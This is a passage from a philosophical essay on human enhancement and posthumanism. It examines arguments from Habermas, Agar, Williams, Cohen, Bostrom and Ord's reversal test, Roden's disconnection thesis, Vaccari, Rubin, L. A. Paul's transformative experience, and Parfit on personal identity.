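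That comparison is less reassuring about posthumans. Tall people live under laws that the rest of society can enforce, but ordinary humans might be unable to enforce laws against a far more capable group. Bostrom accepts that anyone who wants to create a being able to take over the planet must make sure it has humane inclinations. Fukuyama's claim that traits come in packages is harder to assess, because he gives examples but no evidence that the traits can't be separated.

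The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to designing children. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. People can see themselves as the authors of their own lives partly because nobody chose the bodies they started with.
2. Parents who choose a child's genes build their own intentions into that starting point.
3. A child who knows this may be unable to see itself as its parents' equal.
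4. Morality depends on people recognizing one another as free and equal.

According to Levy's review, also titled *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

Bostrom answers that children have as much choice in life when their parents select their genes as when chance does, and that health and intelligence tend to give them more. He also recalls that people in the 1970s predicted children would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned they had come from a test tube, and that this proved entirely false. But the parents of those children weren't choosing their talents, and Habermas cares about how children see themselves, not about how many options they have. His argument is narrower than Kass's, though, because adults who enhance themselves aren't designing anyone else. A society could therefore become posthuman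 without anyone doing what Habermas condemns.

### How much enhancement is too much?

In passages that Blackford quotes in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Agar endorses "moderate" enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what humans can reach now. He rejects "radical" enhancement, which greatly exceeds those levels. His examples of what humans have achieved are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the 122-year life of Jeanne Calment. Agar therefore wants enhancement to stop at almost exactly the point where people become posthuman by Bostrom's 2008 definition.

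Nicholas Agar thinks we would prefer to stay much as we are if we fully understood what radical enhancement involved. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends "species-relativism", the view that experiences which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he adds that we value activities for their internal rewards as well as their results. People who only want to get somewhere quickly can already use cars, but a runner also enjoys the struggle against the limits of a human body. Someone who could run like a cheetah would finish sooner but might lose what made the race worthwhile.

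But under species-relativism, posthuman experiences might be wonderful for posthumans even if they would be worthless to us. Agar therefore gives people now alive a reason not to become posthuman, whether or not they would survive the change as the same people. He doesn't show that a world of posthumans would be worse than ours.

Blackford also doubts that loyalty to our nature requires leaving it alone, since evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. He agrees with Allen Buchanan that we can judge some parts of human nature to be bad, and that there is nothing wrong with changing them if we can do so without endangering the good parts, though Fukuyama would say that we can't.

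### Loyalty to what exists

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended humanity without claiming that it was better than anything else. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death, he argued that the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter, but that humans matter to humans. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without first asking what they are like.

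Some philosophers, whom Williams called personists, think we should care about traits such as rationality and moral agency, whichever species has them. Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams asked them why those traits matter. If they matter because we value them, we value being human too. If they are "simply better", personists seem to need the cosmic point of view after all. Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who decide that removing us would improve the universe. He suspected that personists might collaborate with them. Other people could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a cultural group might resist a stronger group that wanted to absorb it.

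The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could appeal to loyalty in the same way. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, also change the burning building example. If the building contained a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien with all the abilities of a person, they think we would have to save the alien. If the human was a person too, we might be allowed to save the human. So loyalty to humanity may count for something, but not for much unless other things are equal. They suggest it could rest on the shared history in which humans developed their distinctive abilities. Our posthuman descendants would share that history, so this loyalty might extend to them.

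The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general attachment to what already exists. He thought we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something more valuable. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a new pyramid at Giza that would be finer than the Great Pyramid, but building it would require demolishing the original. We might rightly refuse, because we value that particular pyramid and not just the amount of value it contains. People also value things because of a personal connection to them, as a family may keep a shabby dining table that a dead relative built. Cohen thought both reasons applied to humans, who are valuable creatures and also "us". He would not want to eliminate all our bad traits, because they are partly what makes us the creatures we cherish.

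Cohen could accept the necessity claim, since he admits that a replacement may be better. He denies only that this settles what we should do. He also allows that a large enough gain can outweigh the loss. If posthumans would live slightly better than we do, his view favours keeping humanity, but if a human future would miss nine-tenths of the attainable value, it might not. He objects to destroying what we already value, and if posthumans settled other planets while humans kept the Earth, they would destroy nothing that he wanted to preserve. Pugh and colleagues add that life extension can preserve what we value about people, because ageing takes away their memory, senses and strength.

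### Would posthumans understand Shakespeare?

Hoel tries to specify what a good future must keep. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he proposes a "Shakespeare test", which asks whether a future civilization still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate it. If Shakespeare had nothing left to say about parents, lovers and enemies, Hoel thinks, that would be a horror. He uses the test to compare four futures:

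- Nietzsche's future belongs to genetically designed people who are brilliant, beautiful and contemptuous of everyone else. Hoel expects parents to choose traits that benefit their own child, such as intelligence, over traits that benefit the group, such as empathy.
- In Turing's future, intelligent machines take our place, but they may not be conscious.
- The third future comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and scientist who hoped that humanity would form a global brain. Hoel fears that linking brains would merge billions of people into a single stream of consciousness.
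- In Shakespeare's future, humans colonize the galaxy and try new ways of living, but they remain recognizably human.

Hoel admits that even the last of these is a horror in its way, since it may include religious wars and another holocaust. He prefers it because humans also ended slavery, invented antibiotics and love far more often than they kill. One commenter replies that being human is the problem. He says we are wiping out other species because a small inconvenience today feels more real to us than a catastrophe tomorrow, and he would gladly edit that tendency out.

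The first three futures are bad for specific reasons that need not apply to every posthuman future. For example, parents might choose kindness. On machine consciousness, Hoel cites a 2020 survey of philosophers about John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules. Fewer than 18% thought the room understands Chinese. That supports Hoel's view that a machine could behave intelligently without being conscious, but he doesn't claim that every intelligent machine would lack consciousness.

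Hoel's human future is also broader than it sounds. He says its people might even have eliminated disease or death and still find Shakespeare relevant. That would make them posthuman by Bostrom's 2008 definition. Bostrom's music-loving 170-year-old is posthuman by the same definition, and would probably find Shakespeare relevant too. Hoel and Bostrom disagree less about whether a good future could contain posthumans than about how strange those posthumans could be.

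A future might pass Hoel's test even if humans had no control over it. Teslo objects to "handover", in which people live in comfort while a godlike AI decides where civilization goes. She describes a version, which Scott Alexander seems to favour, in which people ask an AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that we could ever be sure the AI was benevolent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world or how people would remain useful to one another. She complains that nobody has explained how most of humanity would get to consent to the handover.

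She objects to the loss of self-determination, not to changes in human nature. An AI could take control without altering anyone's body, and enhanced humans could still govern themselves. Consent might answer part of her objection if people voted for a handover and could later reverse it, but the AI developer she talked to expected humanity's loss of power to be permanent.

### The reversal test

People who resist radical change may have good reasons, or they may just prefer what they are used to. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that status quo bias explains much of the opposition to enhancement. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to exchange one gift for the other. About 90% kept what they had, though roughly half had probably received the gift they liked less.

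Electricity customers in California showed a similar pattern when researchers asked them to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

To check for this bias, Bostrom and Ord ask people who oppose a change to consider the opposite change. Suppose someone thinks that a safe treatment to make everyone slightly more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. Almost nobody thinks it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent either. But if both changes would make things worse, our present level of intelligence must be a local optimum, better than the levels just above and below it. Most levels aren't, so it would be surprising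 if ours were. Opponents of the treatment therefore need to explain why it is, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The "double reversal test" adds a scenario in which a poison in the water supply is about to lower the average IQ from 100 to 95. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently adds five points, so everyone takes it and the average stays at 100. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 on the old scale unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep it at 100. And if it is good to let the average rise to 105, it seems good to reach 105 by taking the therapy now, when there is no poison. People who decide against adding poison have already taken into account the drawbacks and risks of living in a more intelligent society.

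The tests also apply to lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council Kass chaired worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and even wondered whether people already live too long. It then said it would not want to shorten the average lifespan. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to give a convincing argument that a longer maximum lifespan and a shorter one would both be worse than the present one.

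### Which objections survive the test?

Some resistance to change is easy to justify. Making everyone four inches taller would mean redesigning clothes, cars and buildings for no obvious benefit, so the cost is reason enough not to do it. The cost of adapting schools to cleverer children is a weaker objection, because people would pay it once and benefit permanently. Such costs matter less the longer the future is, unless the transition might end in disaster.

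Risk can also justify staying human, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as literature, science and most of our humour, or dangers such as nuclear weapons. A catastrophe that wiped out its descendants would have prevented any later gains.

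Objections about fairness are more complicated. If only the rich could afford a cognitive enhancement, the reversal test would be to ask whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say yes. Bostrom and Ord also point out that we don't ban expensive AIDS drugs even though some patients can't get them. But they concede that equality can be at a local optimum. If a person's welfare is exactly average, raising or lowering it makes society less equal.

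The argument from attachment survives the charge of status quo bias because it doesn't depend on the present being best. A family can keep its old table without thinking that every other table would be worse. Williams and Cohen can likewise prefer humanity without claiming that any small change to our intelligence would make things worse. Some of Savulescu's work treats Cohen's conservatism as possible status quo bias, but if we really do have extra reasons to keep existing things, favouring them isn't a mistake. Bostrom and Ord set out to correct judgements about consequences, and they leave open whether other moral considerations also matter.

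The tests are also weaker against Agar. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Someone could agree that an extra five IQ points would be good and still think that an extra 500 would be terrible. Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the poison story many times, each with a new therapy and a further rise in intelligence, and ask at which point anyone would rather keep the brain damage. This challenges Agar to say where the benefits stop, but he could reply that they fade gradually, as they do with extra food. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) also argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they overlook one way of answering it.

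### Evidence about radically different lives

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers take this as evidence that we value contact with reality as well as pleasure. People's answers may also show how they judge lives very different from their own.

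In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. The figure was 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people refused Nozick's offer only because they wanted contact with reality, more of the students should have left, at least when nothing terrible awaited them. Many seem to have preferred whichever life they already had, which could reflect bias or attachment to friends and projects, even simulated ones.

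In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. 55% chose reality, compared with 84% in a version closer to Nozick's. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that about three in ten people would enter the machine, but about half would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and about nine in ten would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. So people may object less to becoming more capable than to leaving the world they know.

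They are much warier of permanent implants. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. It found that 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. But 64% favoured using brain implants to treat age-related mental decline, and 77% to help paralysed people move. Concerns about safety and fairness may explain some of the opposition. Under the double reversal test, though, people who welcome an implant that restores lost abilities but reject one that adds new ones have to explain why the present human level is the right place to stop.

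## The case that posthuman lives cannot be judged in advance

People who welcome or fear radical enhancement usually assume they can compare posthuman lives with ours. In *Posthuman Life*, Roden argues that this debate "projects a human face onto an empty screen", as his publisher puts it. Our successors might be neither the upgraded humans that optimists imagine nor the degraded ones that pessimists imagine.

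Roden thinks this creates a dilemma. Our technology may one day produce posthumans, so it would be irresponsible to ignore them when deciding what to build. But to take them into account we would have to evaluate their lives, and that may be impossible. His example is Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and break up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful, but people who met real posthumans might find it much harder to tell.

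### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden's posthumans are our descendants that technical changes have freed from the human network. He calls this break "disconnection". The descent can be very indirect. For example, humans might build a robot that designs an artificial organism, which then designs something that looks nothing like us. Roden compares disconnection to a new species budding off from an old one, and thinks it could happen gradually.

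This definition leaves open what posthumans are like. If all humans necessarily shared some essence, such as the capacity for moral choice, we could judge posthumans by what they had lost. Roden compares this method to negative theology, which describes God only by what he is not. But he doubts that such essences exist, because scientists don't seem to need them to explain how species or societies arise.

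Posthuman minds may also lack the features that our ethical theories rely on. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that our sense of being a self depends on having sense organs and limbs that belong to a single body. A swarm of mobile processors might have experiences without any sense of being someone whose life could go well or badly. Liberals value people's ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, but it's unclear how this standard would apply to the swarm.

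In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter its own structure as finely as it likes without losing this ability. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but can't be inferred from them. The agent could then never work out what a change to its body would make it believe or want, so it would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. Roden accepts that such agents may be impossible in a world like ours, but he uses them to suggest that our idea of an agent may be parochial.

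His argument about evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. Knowing that posthumans would descend from us and live independently tells us nothing about what their lives would be like.
2. The morally important features of a disconnection would appear only as it happened, and nobody could predict them from how things stood beforehand.
3. So nobody can evaluate posthuman lives before posthumans exist.
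4. Because our technology might produce posthumans, we have an interest in evaluating their lives.
5. So we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

Roden allows that posthumans might be understandable in principle. The technology that produced them might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways. In the 2011 abstract of his paper, he says it would be better to become posthuman than to watch others do it, since those who took part might be able to shape posthuman life.

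The second premise is plausible when applied to details. When Boole and Frege developed formal logic in the nineteenth century, nobody could have foreseen that programming languages would depend on it. But we can be unable to predict which posthumans will exist and still be able to evaluate some of them. Suppose Bostrom's music-loving 170-year-old and his friends uploaded themselves and left to settle another star. They would be posthuman in Roden's sense, and we could say quite a lot about whether their lives were good.

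The last step is weaker, because an interest in knowing something doesn't justify every way of finding out. A walker has an interest in knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous, but eating it is a bad way to find out. Disconnection is an especially risky experiment because posthumans, by Roden's definition, can survive without us, so we might be unable to stop them if we disliked what we learned.

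Roden anticipates an appeal to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause great harm. He replies that the strictest version would forbid almost every decision about technology, including decisions to give one up, because the long-run effects are always uncertain. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of possible harm, and he thinks we won't have any until a disconnection is close. In the 2011 abstract he adds that precaution is justified only if we know the worst case, and that we don't know it.

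But Roden himself says that some disconnections could quickly wipe out humanity, or do something even worse. That possibility is bad enough to justify caution, even if we can't describe the worst case. We also won't get evidence that posthumans would be good any earlier than evidence that they would be bad. A review of his book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that we might not notice the transition to posthumanity until it had already happened. The reviewer finds Roden's rather optimistic ending surprising.

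### Can an unknown future be a reason?

Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, criticizes the argument that we should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off. His argument is roughly:

1. The only morally compelling reason to pursue posthumanity is that it would be better than our present condition.
2. Posthumanity would be the combined result of countless separate decisions by people with different values, which might themselves change along the way.
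3. So nobody can work out what posthumanity would be like or how much good it would contain.
4. Something unknown can't be a reason for doing anything.
5. So the prospect of posthumanity gives us no reason to pursue enhancement.

Vaccari doesn't think we can assume that greater capacities will lead to better lives. Someone whose parents gave him a genius for mathematics might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. Vaccari also borrows the example of Cynthia, who uses her great empathy to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retired people, though it could have made her a kind social worker. Competition makes the outcome even harder to predict. If half the population enhances itself to win jobs or partners, the other half may have to do the same to keep up.

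He finds four theories of value in Bostrom's work and thinks none of them solves the problem:

- We could compare how good different lives are for the people living them. This might help parents choose between two possible children, but it won't tell them what later generations will choose.
- Some capacities, such as memory, may be valuable in themselves. But it doesn't follow that more memory is always better.
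- We could rely on values that nearly everyone shares. Vaccari doubts that transhumanist values are shared widely enough, and cites an observation that Asian cultures shaped by Buddhism and Confucianism tend not to hold them.
- Something may be valuable for us now if we would value it once we were fully acquainted with it. Agar objects that posthumans with a keener sense of smell might love the scent of dog excrement, which is no reason for us to value it or to make our children love it.

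Vaccari applies the same argument to bioconservatives. If nobody knows what posthumanity would be like, the prediction that it would be appalling is no better a reason to reject enhancement than the prediction that it would be wonderful is to pursue it.

His fourth premise is too strong if "unknown" just means uncertain. People buy insurance without knowing whether their house will burn down. They also don't usually need to calculate a change's distant effects to have a reason to make it. Nobody in 1500 could have predicted what mass literacy would do, but parents still had good reasons to teach their children to read.

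Those reasons, though, came from what reading would do for the children, not from the prospect of a distant literate civilization. This fits Vaccari's recommendation to judge enhancements case by case. He argues persuasively that a drug that improves memory doesn't become more worthwhile just because it is a step towards posthumanity. But his case is weaker against Bostrom's claim that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, because we can judge a life from a description without being able to predict whether anyone will live it.

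### Do the goals keep their meaning?

Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, thinks transhumanists promise one thing and deliver another. They win support by promising healthier, happier and longer lives, but in his view people understand these goals in relation to human limits, which transhumanists want to remove. If so, the words for these goals will have changed their meaning by the time anyone becomes posthuman, and we can't justify the result by their current meanings. Rubin concludes that believing a posthuman future will be good is a matter of faith.

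For example, doctors might first connect brains to machines to help paralysed people move. If these connections became common, people might start to regard anyone without one as disabled. Rubin also discusses David Pearce, a transhumanist who wants to engineer brains so that people are always happy, and to rescue any other suffering creatures in the universe. Rubin asks how we would feel if aliens arrived to do the same for us. He thinks a sufficiently advanced act of benevolence would be indistinguishable from malevolence.

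Rubin also argues that some virtues depend on our limits. Compassion is good because we have separate bodies and can suffer, and we admire people for trying to become better because it is hard. If posthumans could just buy an upgrade, there might be nothing to admire. Transhumanists often say that everyone should be free to choose, but he replies that posthumans may not value choice or diversity. He sees a hint of nihilism in a movement that wants to overcome every limit without saying what a good life is.

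Rubin's argument is more convincing for some goals than for others. "Longer" keeps its meaning, since 500 years is longer than 80 in the ordinary sense. "Healthier" may come to involve a higher standard, but a 170-year-old who can run, think clearly and sleep without pain is healthy in a way we already understand. The argument is stronger for happiness, because people already disagree about whether constant bliss produced by brain engineering would count as happiness. It is strongest for compassion if posthumans have no separate selves, since they might then have no use for it. So the goals lose their meaning only in some posthuman futures.

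### Choosing an experience nobody has had

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) raises a related problem about ordinary life. She begins with Mary, a scientist in a famous thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then, she can't know whether she will find it delightful or frightening.

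Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be them, for instance by replacing their deepest preferences. She thinks having a first child is usually both.

This makes it hard to use decision theory, which involves multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If an operation has a 50% chance of giving someone a life worth 100 units and a 50% chance of a life worth 20, its expected value is 60. But someone who can't know what either life would be like may have no way to assign the values 100 and 20.

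Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's idea to enhancement:

1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if the chooser has enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough of this information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements would be transformative experiences.
4. So it may be impossible to choose some enhancements rationally.

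They imagine a game show contestant who must choose between two boxes of money, one orange and fluffy, the other purple and shiny. The contestant has plenty of information, but none of it helps to show which box contains more money. A person deciding whether to undergo a radical enhancement might be in the same position.

The conclusion does not rule out every reason for choosing a posthuman life. In a passage from her book quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says people may still be able to decide rationally to have a child, but not by imagining what it would be like for them. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that enhancement might still be good for society, although they think the lack of personal reasons weakens the case for it. Paul also applies her argument to people who decide to remain childless because of how they imagine parenthood. Similarly, someone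 who refuses to become posthuman because the life sounds empty may know no more about it than someone who is eager to try it. This is a problem for Agar's claim about what we would prefer if we fully understood radical enhancement.

One of the two main replies from critics is that unfamiliar experiences often resemble familiar ones. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that we can often use these resemblances to estimate how desirable an experience would be. For example, someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can learn something about it from eating green and red ones. Paul answers that if a person's earlier experiences are similar enough, the new one isn't transformative for them. This answer protects her argument, but may mean that it applies to fewer enhancements.

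The other reply is that we can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty and her colleagues imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience that they can't describe. It seems rational to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that people who rely on reports that an experience is good aren't choosing based on what it is like, and that for major life choices they need to assign the values themselves. But it isn't obvious why a choice must be authentic in this way to be rational.

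The mystery box is a poor model for the first posthumans, though. Prospective parents can talk to people who already have children, but the first person to gain a new sense or join a group mind will have nobody to ask. Later volunteers will have reports, but these may mislead them. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example about childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't assume her chance is 50%. Early posthumans might likewise be unusually adventurous people who enjoy changes that others would hate.

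### What people can judge already

Bostrom accepts that our ability to imagine posthuman life "trails off" as we look further ahead. But in a passage Vaccari quotes, he says we can make out "some of the nearer shores" well enough to make it plausible that becoming posthuman could be good for us. We know what it is like to be healthy, to understand something difficult and to enjoy music, so we can say something about a life with much more of each. This is a good reply in the case of his 170-year-old, but it doesn't extend to the swarm.

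He also suggests exploring posthuman values gradually. People could take a small step, see how they liked it, and then decide whether to go further. Rubin replies that transhumanists won't stop at moderate changes, and that a posthuman life might count as "worthwhile" only by values we can't yet grasp. Small steps might also lead to a result that nobody would have chosen at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that love can transform people through a series of small events, such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which is transformative. Similarly, each of a hundred enhancements might seem good to people who already had the previous ones. Blackford favours an incremental approach, but he doesn't think being open to changing our values entirely solves the problem when the change is so dramatic.

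Some distant futures are still easy to rank. We don't need to understand a mind fully to know that constant agony is bad for it. A world without any experience is better than one of constant agony and worse than one full of joyful lives. Roden could reply that words like "agony" may not apply to minds without a self, and we may have to leave those minds unranked. But even an incomplete ranking is enough to stop anyone from defending the sufficiency claim by appealing to our ignorance.

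The sceptics' argument is a stronger objection to the necessity claim, which depends on how large the gap in value is between posthuman lives and ours. We may be able to show that some posthuman lives similar to our own would be better, but a much larger gap would probably have to come from stranger lives that we can't evaluate. If nobody can say whether those lives are worth ten times as much as ours or nothing at all, the necessity claim lacks support. It could still be true, and our ignorance doesn't support the view that a human future would be just as good.

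Uncertainty can be a reason to keep options open. Suppose a transformation is equally likely to make the future 100 units better or 100 units worse than staying human. Going ahead irrevocably has an expected value of zero, and so does banning it forever. But if people could find out the result first, they could go ahead only if it was good. The expected value would then be 50, minus any value lost in finding out.

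Waiting may mean a considerable loss. Vaccari quotes Bostrom's remark that 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. He replies that 40,000 children die every day from starvation and easily preventable diseases, and that we could save them without any new technology. Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. If Roden is right that nobody can learn about posthumans without making them, waiting alone won't help.

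But people could learn from less drastic experiments. They could extend healthy life by a few decades, or give volunteers a new sense that doctors could later switch off, while everyone involved still depended on human society. These experiments might reveal little about swarm minds, but they would extend the range of lives people could judge from experience. Ignorance alone is not a reason for either caution or experiment, but because some changes are irreversible, it is a reason to prefer experiments that people can stop to either a rush to disconnection or a permanent ban.

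## Whether humans would be improved or replaced

A football club can get better by replacing all its players, even though none of the old players improves. The world can likewise get better by replacing the people in it, but a change improves a person only if that person survives it. So two people could agree that a posthuman world would be far better than ours and still disagree about whether it would be good for humans.

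The necessity claim doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it concerns how good a future is rather than what happened to the people who came before. Even if every very good future is posthuman, the posthumans in it might be us, our descendants, or unrelated beings living after humans have disappeared.

### Three routes to the same population

Suppose that in 2400 eight billion posthumans live on Earth, all healthy, brilliant and happy. Three histories could lead to this population. In each, Ana, who is 30 today, represents everyone now alive.

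- Transformation: Ana takes one treatment after another, stops ageing, and gradually becomes one of the eight billion.
- Descent: Ana dies at 90. Each generation of her family enhances its children a little more, and her distant descendants are among the eight billion.
- Replacement: in 2050 a virus kills Ana and everyone else. Machines that outlast them later build eight billion posthumans from scratch.

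If only the final population mattered, our only reason to prefer one history to another would be how much people suffered along the way. But Ana can enjoy a posthuman life only if she is transformed.

Enhancement benefits our descendants less clearly than it seems to. Editing an embryo may give a particular child a better life, but parents who choose a healthy embryo from several have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Enhancements would also affect who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without the enhancements. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The people of 2400 might live better than the people who would otherwise have existed, but hardly any of them would be better off than they themselves would have been.

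The human population already turns over completely every 120 years or so, and nobody calls that extinction. If being replaced is worse than having posthuman descendants, it can't be just because different individuals are alive at the end.

A world of eight billion happy posthumans would clearly be better than the empty planet that worried Lavazza and Vilaça. It is harder to say whether that world would also be better than a world in which Ana's family had lived on.

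### Could becoming posthuman be good for us?

Bostrom's thesis that becoming posthuman could be very good for us is about transformation. He considers three reasons to doubt it, using an imaginary man called Joe Bloggs. Bloggs agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, but it doesn't follow that Bloggs would benefit from becoming Haydn.

One reason is that Bloggs might not survive the change. He would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and whole personality, so the process might amount to killing him and making a Haydn. Bostrom replies that someone becoming posthuman could keep all of these. This is clearest with longer life. If a scientist were going to stop Bostrom's ageing while he slept tonight, he might worry that a failed treatment would keep him from waking up, but not that a successful one would.

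He thinks radical changes to the mind are less clear-cut. The case for saying that the person survives is strongest, in his view, if:

- the changes add or strengthen capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- they happen gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- the person can still use the old capacities from time to time;
- old memories remain, along with many basic desires and dispositions;
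- many old relationships remain;
- the change fits the person's life story and self-image.

Bostrom doesn't require all seven conditions, and says we shouldn't hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. Even his cheerful story is somewhat hard to reconcile with the condition about relationships. Early on, while still within the normal human range, its hero gives up weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends with more serious interests.

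His best argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults have much greater mental capacities than babies, don't remember being babies, and have lost the ability to learn a new language without an accent. On a loose standard of identity, the baby survives these changes, and a person could also survive becoming posthuman. On a strict standard, the baby doesn't survive, but nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

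This shows that losing one's identity in a strict sense isn't always a misfortune. But a baby has no marriage, convictions or half-finished novel to lose. If a 40-year-old changed as much as a baby does in growing up, her husband might reasonably feel that he had lost her, even if the result were brilliant.

Bloggs may also have commitments that he couldn't keep as a posthuman. Suppose he is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and one of those wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might then be bad for Bloggs overall, but thinks this is a special case. People could complete most of their projects better with more time and ability, and could often keep their promises as well. That is enough for his thesis, which allows exceptions, though there could be a great many if couples disagreed about enhancement as often as they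 do about having children.

The remaining doubt is whether humans would benefit from a posthuman way of life. It would not be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron. A thriving clover thrives just as much as a thriving rhododendron, so the clover would gain nothing, and it would presumably cease to exist. Perhaps a human life can likewise go well or badly only as a human life. Posthumans might then flourish in their own way, but we would gain nothing by becoming posthuman.

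Bostrom thinks that part of this worry is the worry about identity again, and that the rest depends on a misleading comparison. A clover needs water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas people have interests that depend on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. People's roles can also change. A farmer has reason to tend her crops, but that doesn't give her a reason to remain a farmer. Humans need sleep, but that is no reason to refuse to become a being that doesn't. And if the purpose of human life is to reason, as Aristotle thought, posthumans with better minds could fulfil it better than we do.

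He is surely right about sleep, but many of us would refuse a drug that removed our need for friends, even though people without that need might have no reason to make any. Bostrom allows for such "categorical" interests, which give people a reason not to change in ways that would remove those interests. He treats them as commitments that some individuals may have, and denies that human nature gives everyone a reason to stay human. Even if he is right about human nature, the wish to keep caring about one's friends could be common enough to rule out many kinds of posthuman life for most people.

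### Parfit on what matters in survival

People who worry about identity assume that it matters a great deal whether the posthuman would be the same person. Parfit denied this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He couldn't be both, because they were two different people, and he had no more reason to think he was one than the other. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so it would be absurd to treat the success of both as equivalent to death.

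Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of memories, intentions, traits and the like that carry over, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. A woman of 90 may remember little of being 20, but she remembers being 70, at 70 she remembered being 50, and so on back to 20. Connectedness comes in degrees, whereas identity doesn't, since a future person either is the same person as someone alive today or isn't.

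On this view, we can ask how much of Ana's memory, character and plans would be left in 2400 without deciding whether she would still be Ana. The philosopher Walter Glannon thinks that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable because too little would be left. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take him hundreds of years, and that enhanced memory could deal with forgetting. He adds that Glannon's argument would imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, since small children don't make plans for decades ahead.

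Parfit's view makes the three routes harder to separate. If almost nothing of Ana's present mind remained after 400 years, the posthuman she had become would be more like a descendant than a later stage of her life. Nina Panickssery considers a similar case in *Why I am not a successionist*, asking whether she would edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant grandchild. She isn't sure, but thinks she might if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

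Replacement can also come closer to survival. Suppose the machines in Ana's story had scans of everyone's brain and used them to rebuild the dead. No human body would have survived the virus. But Parfit thought any cause of psychological continuity was good enough, so on his view the victims would have kept what matters in survival.

### What makes descent different?

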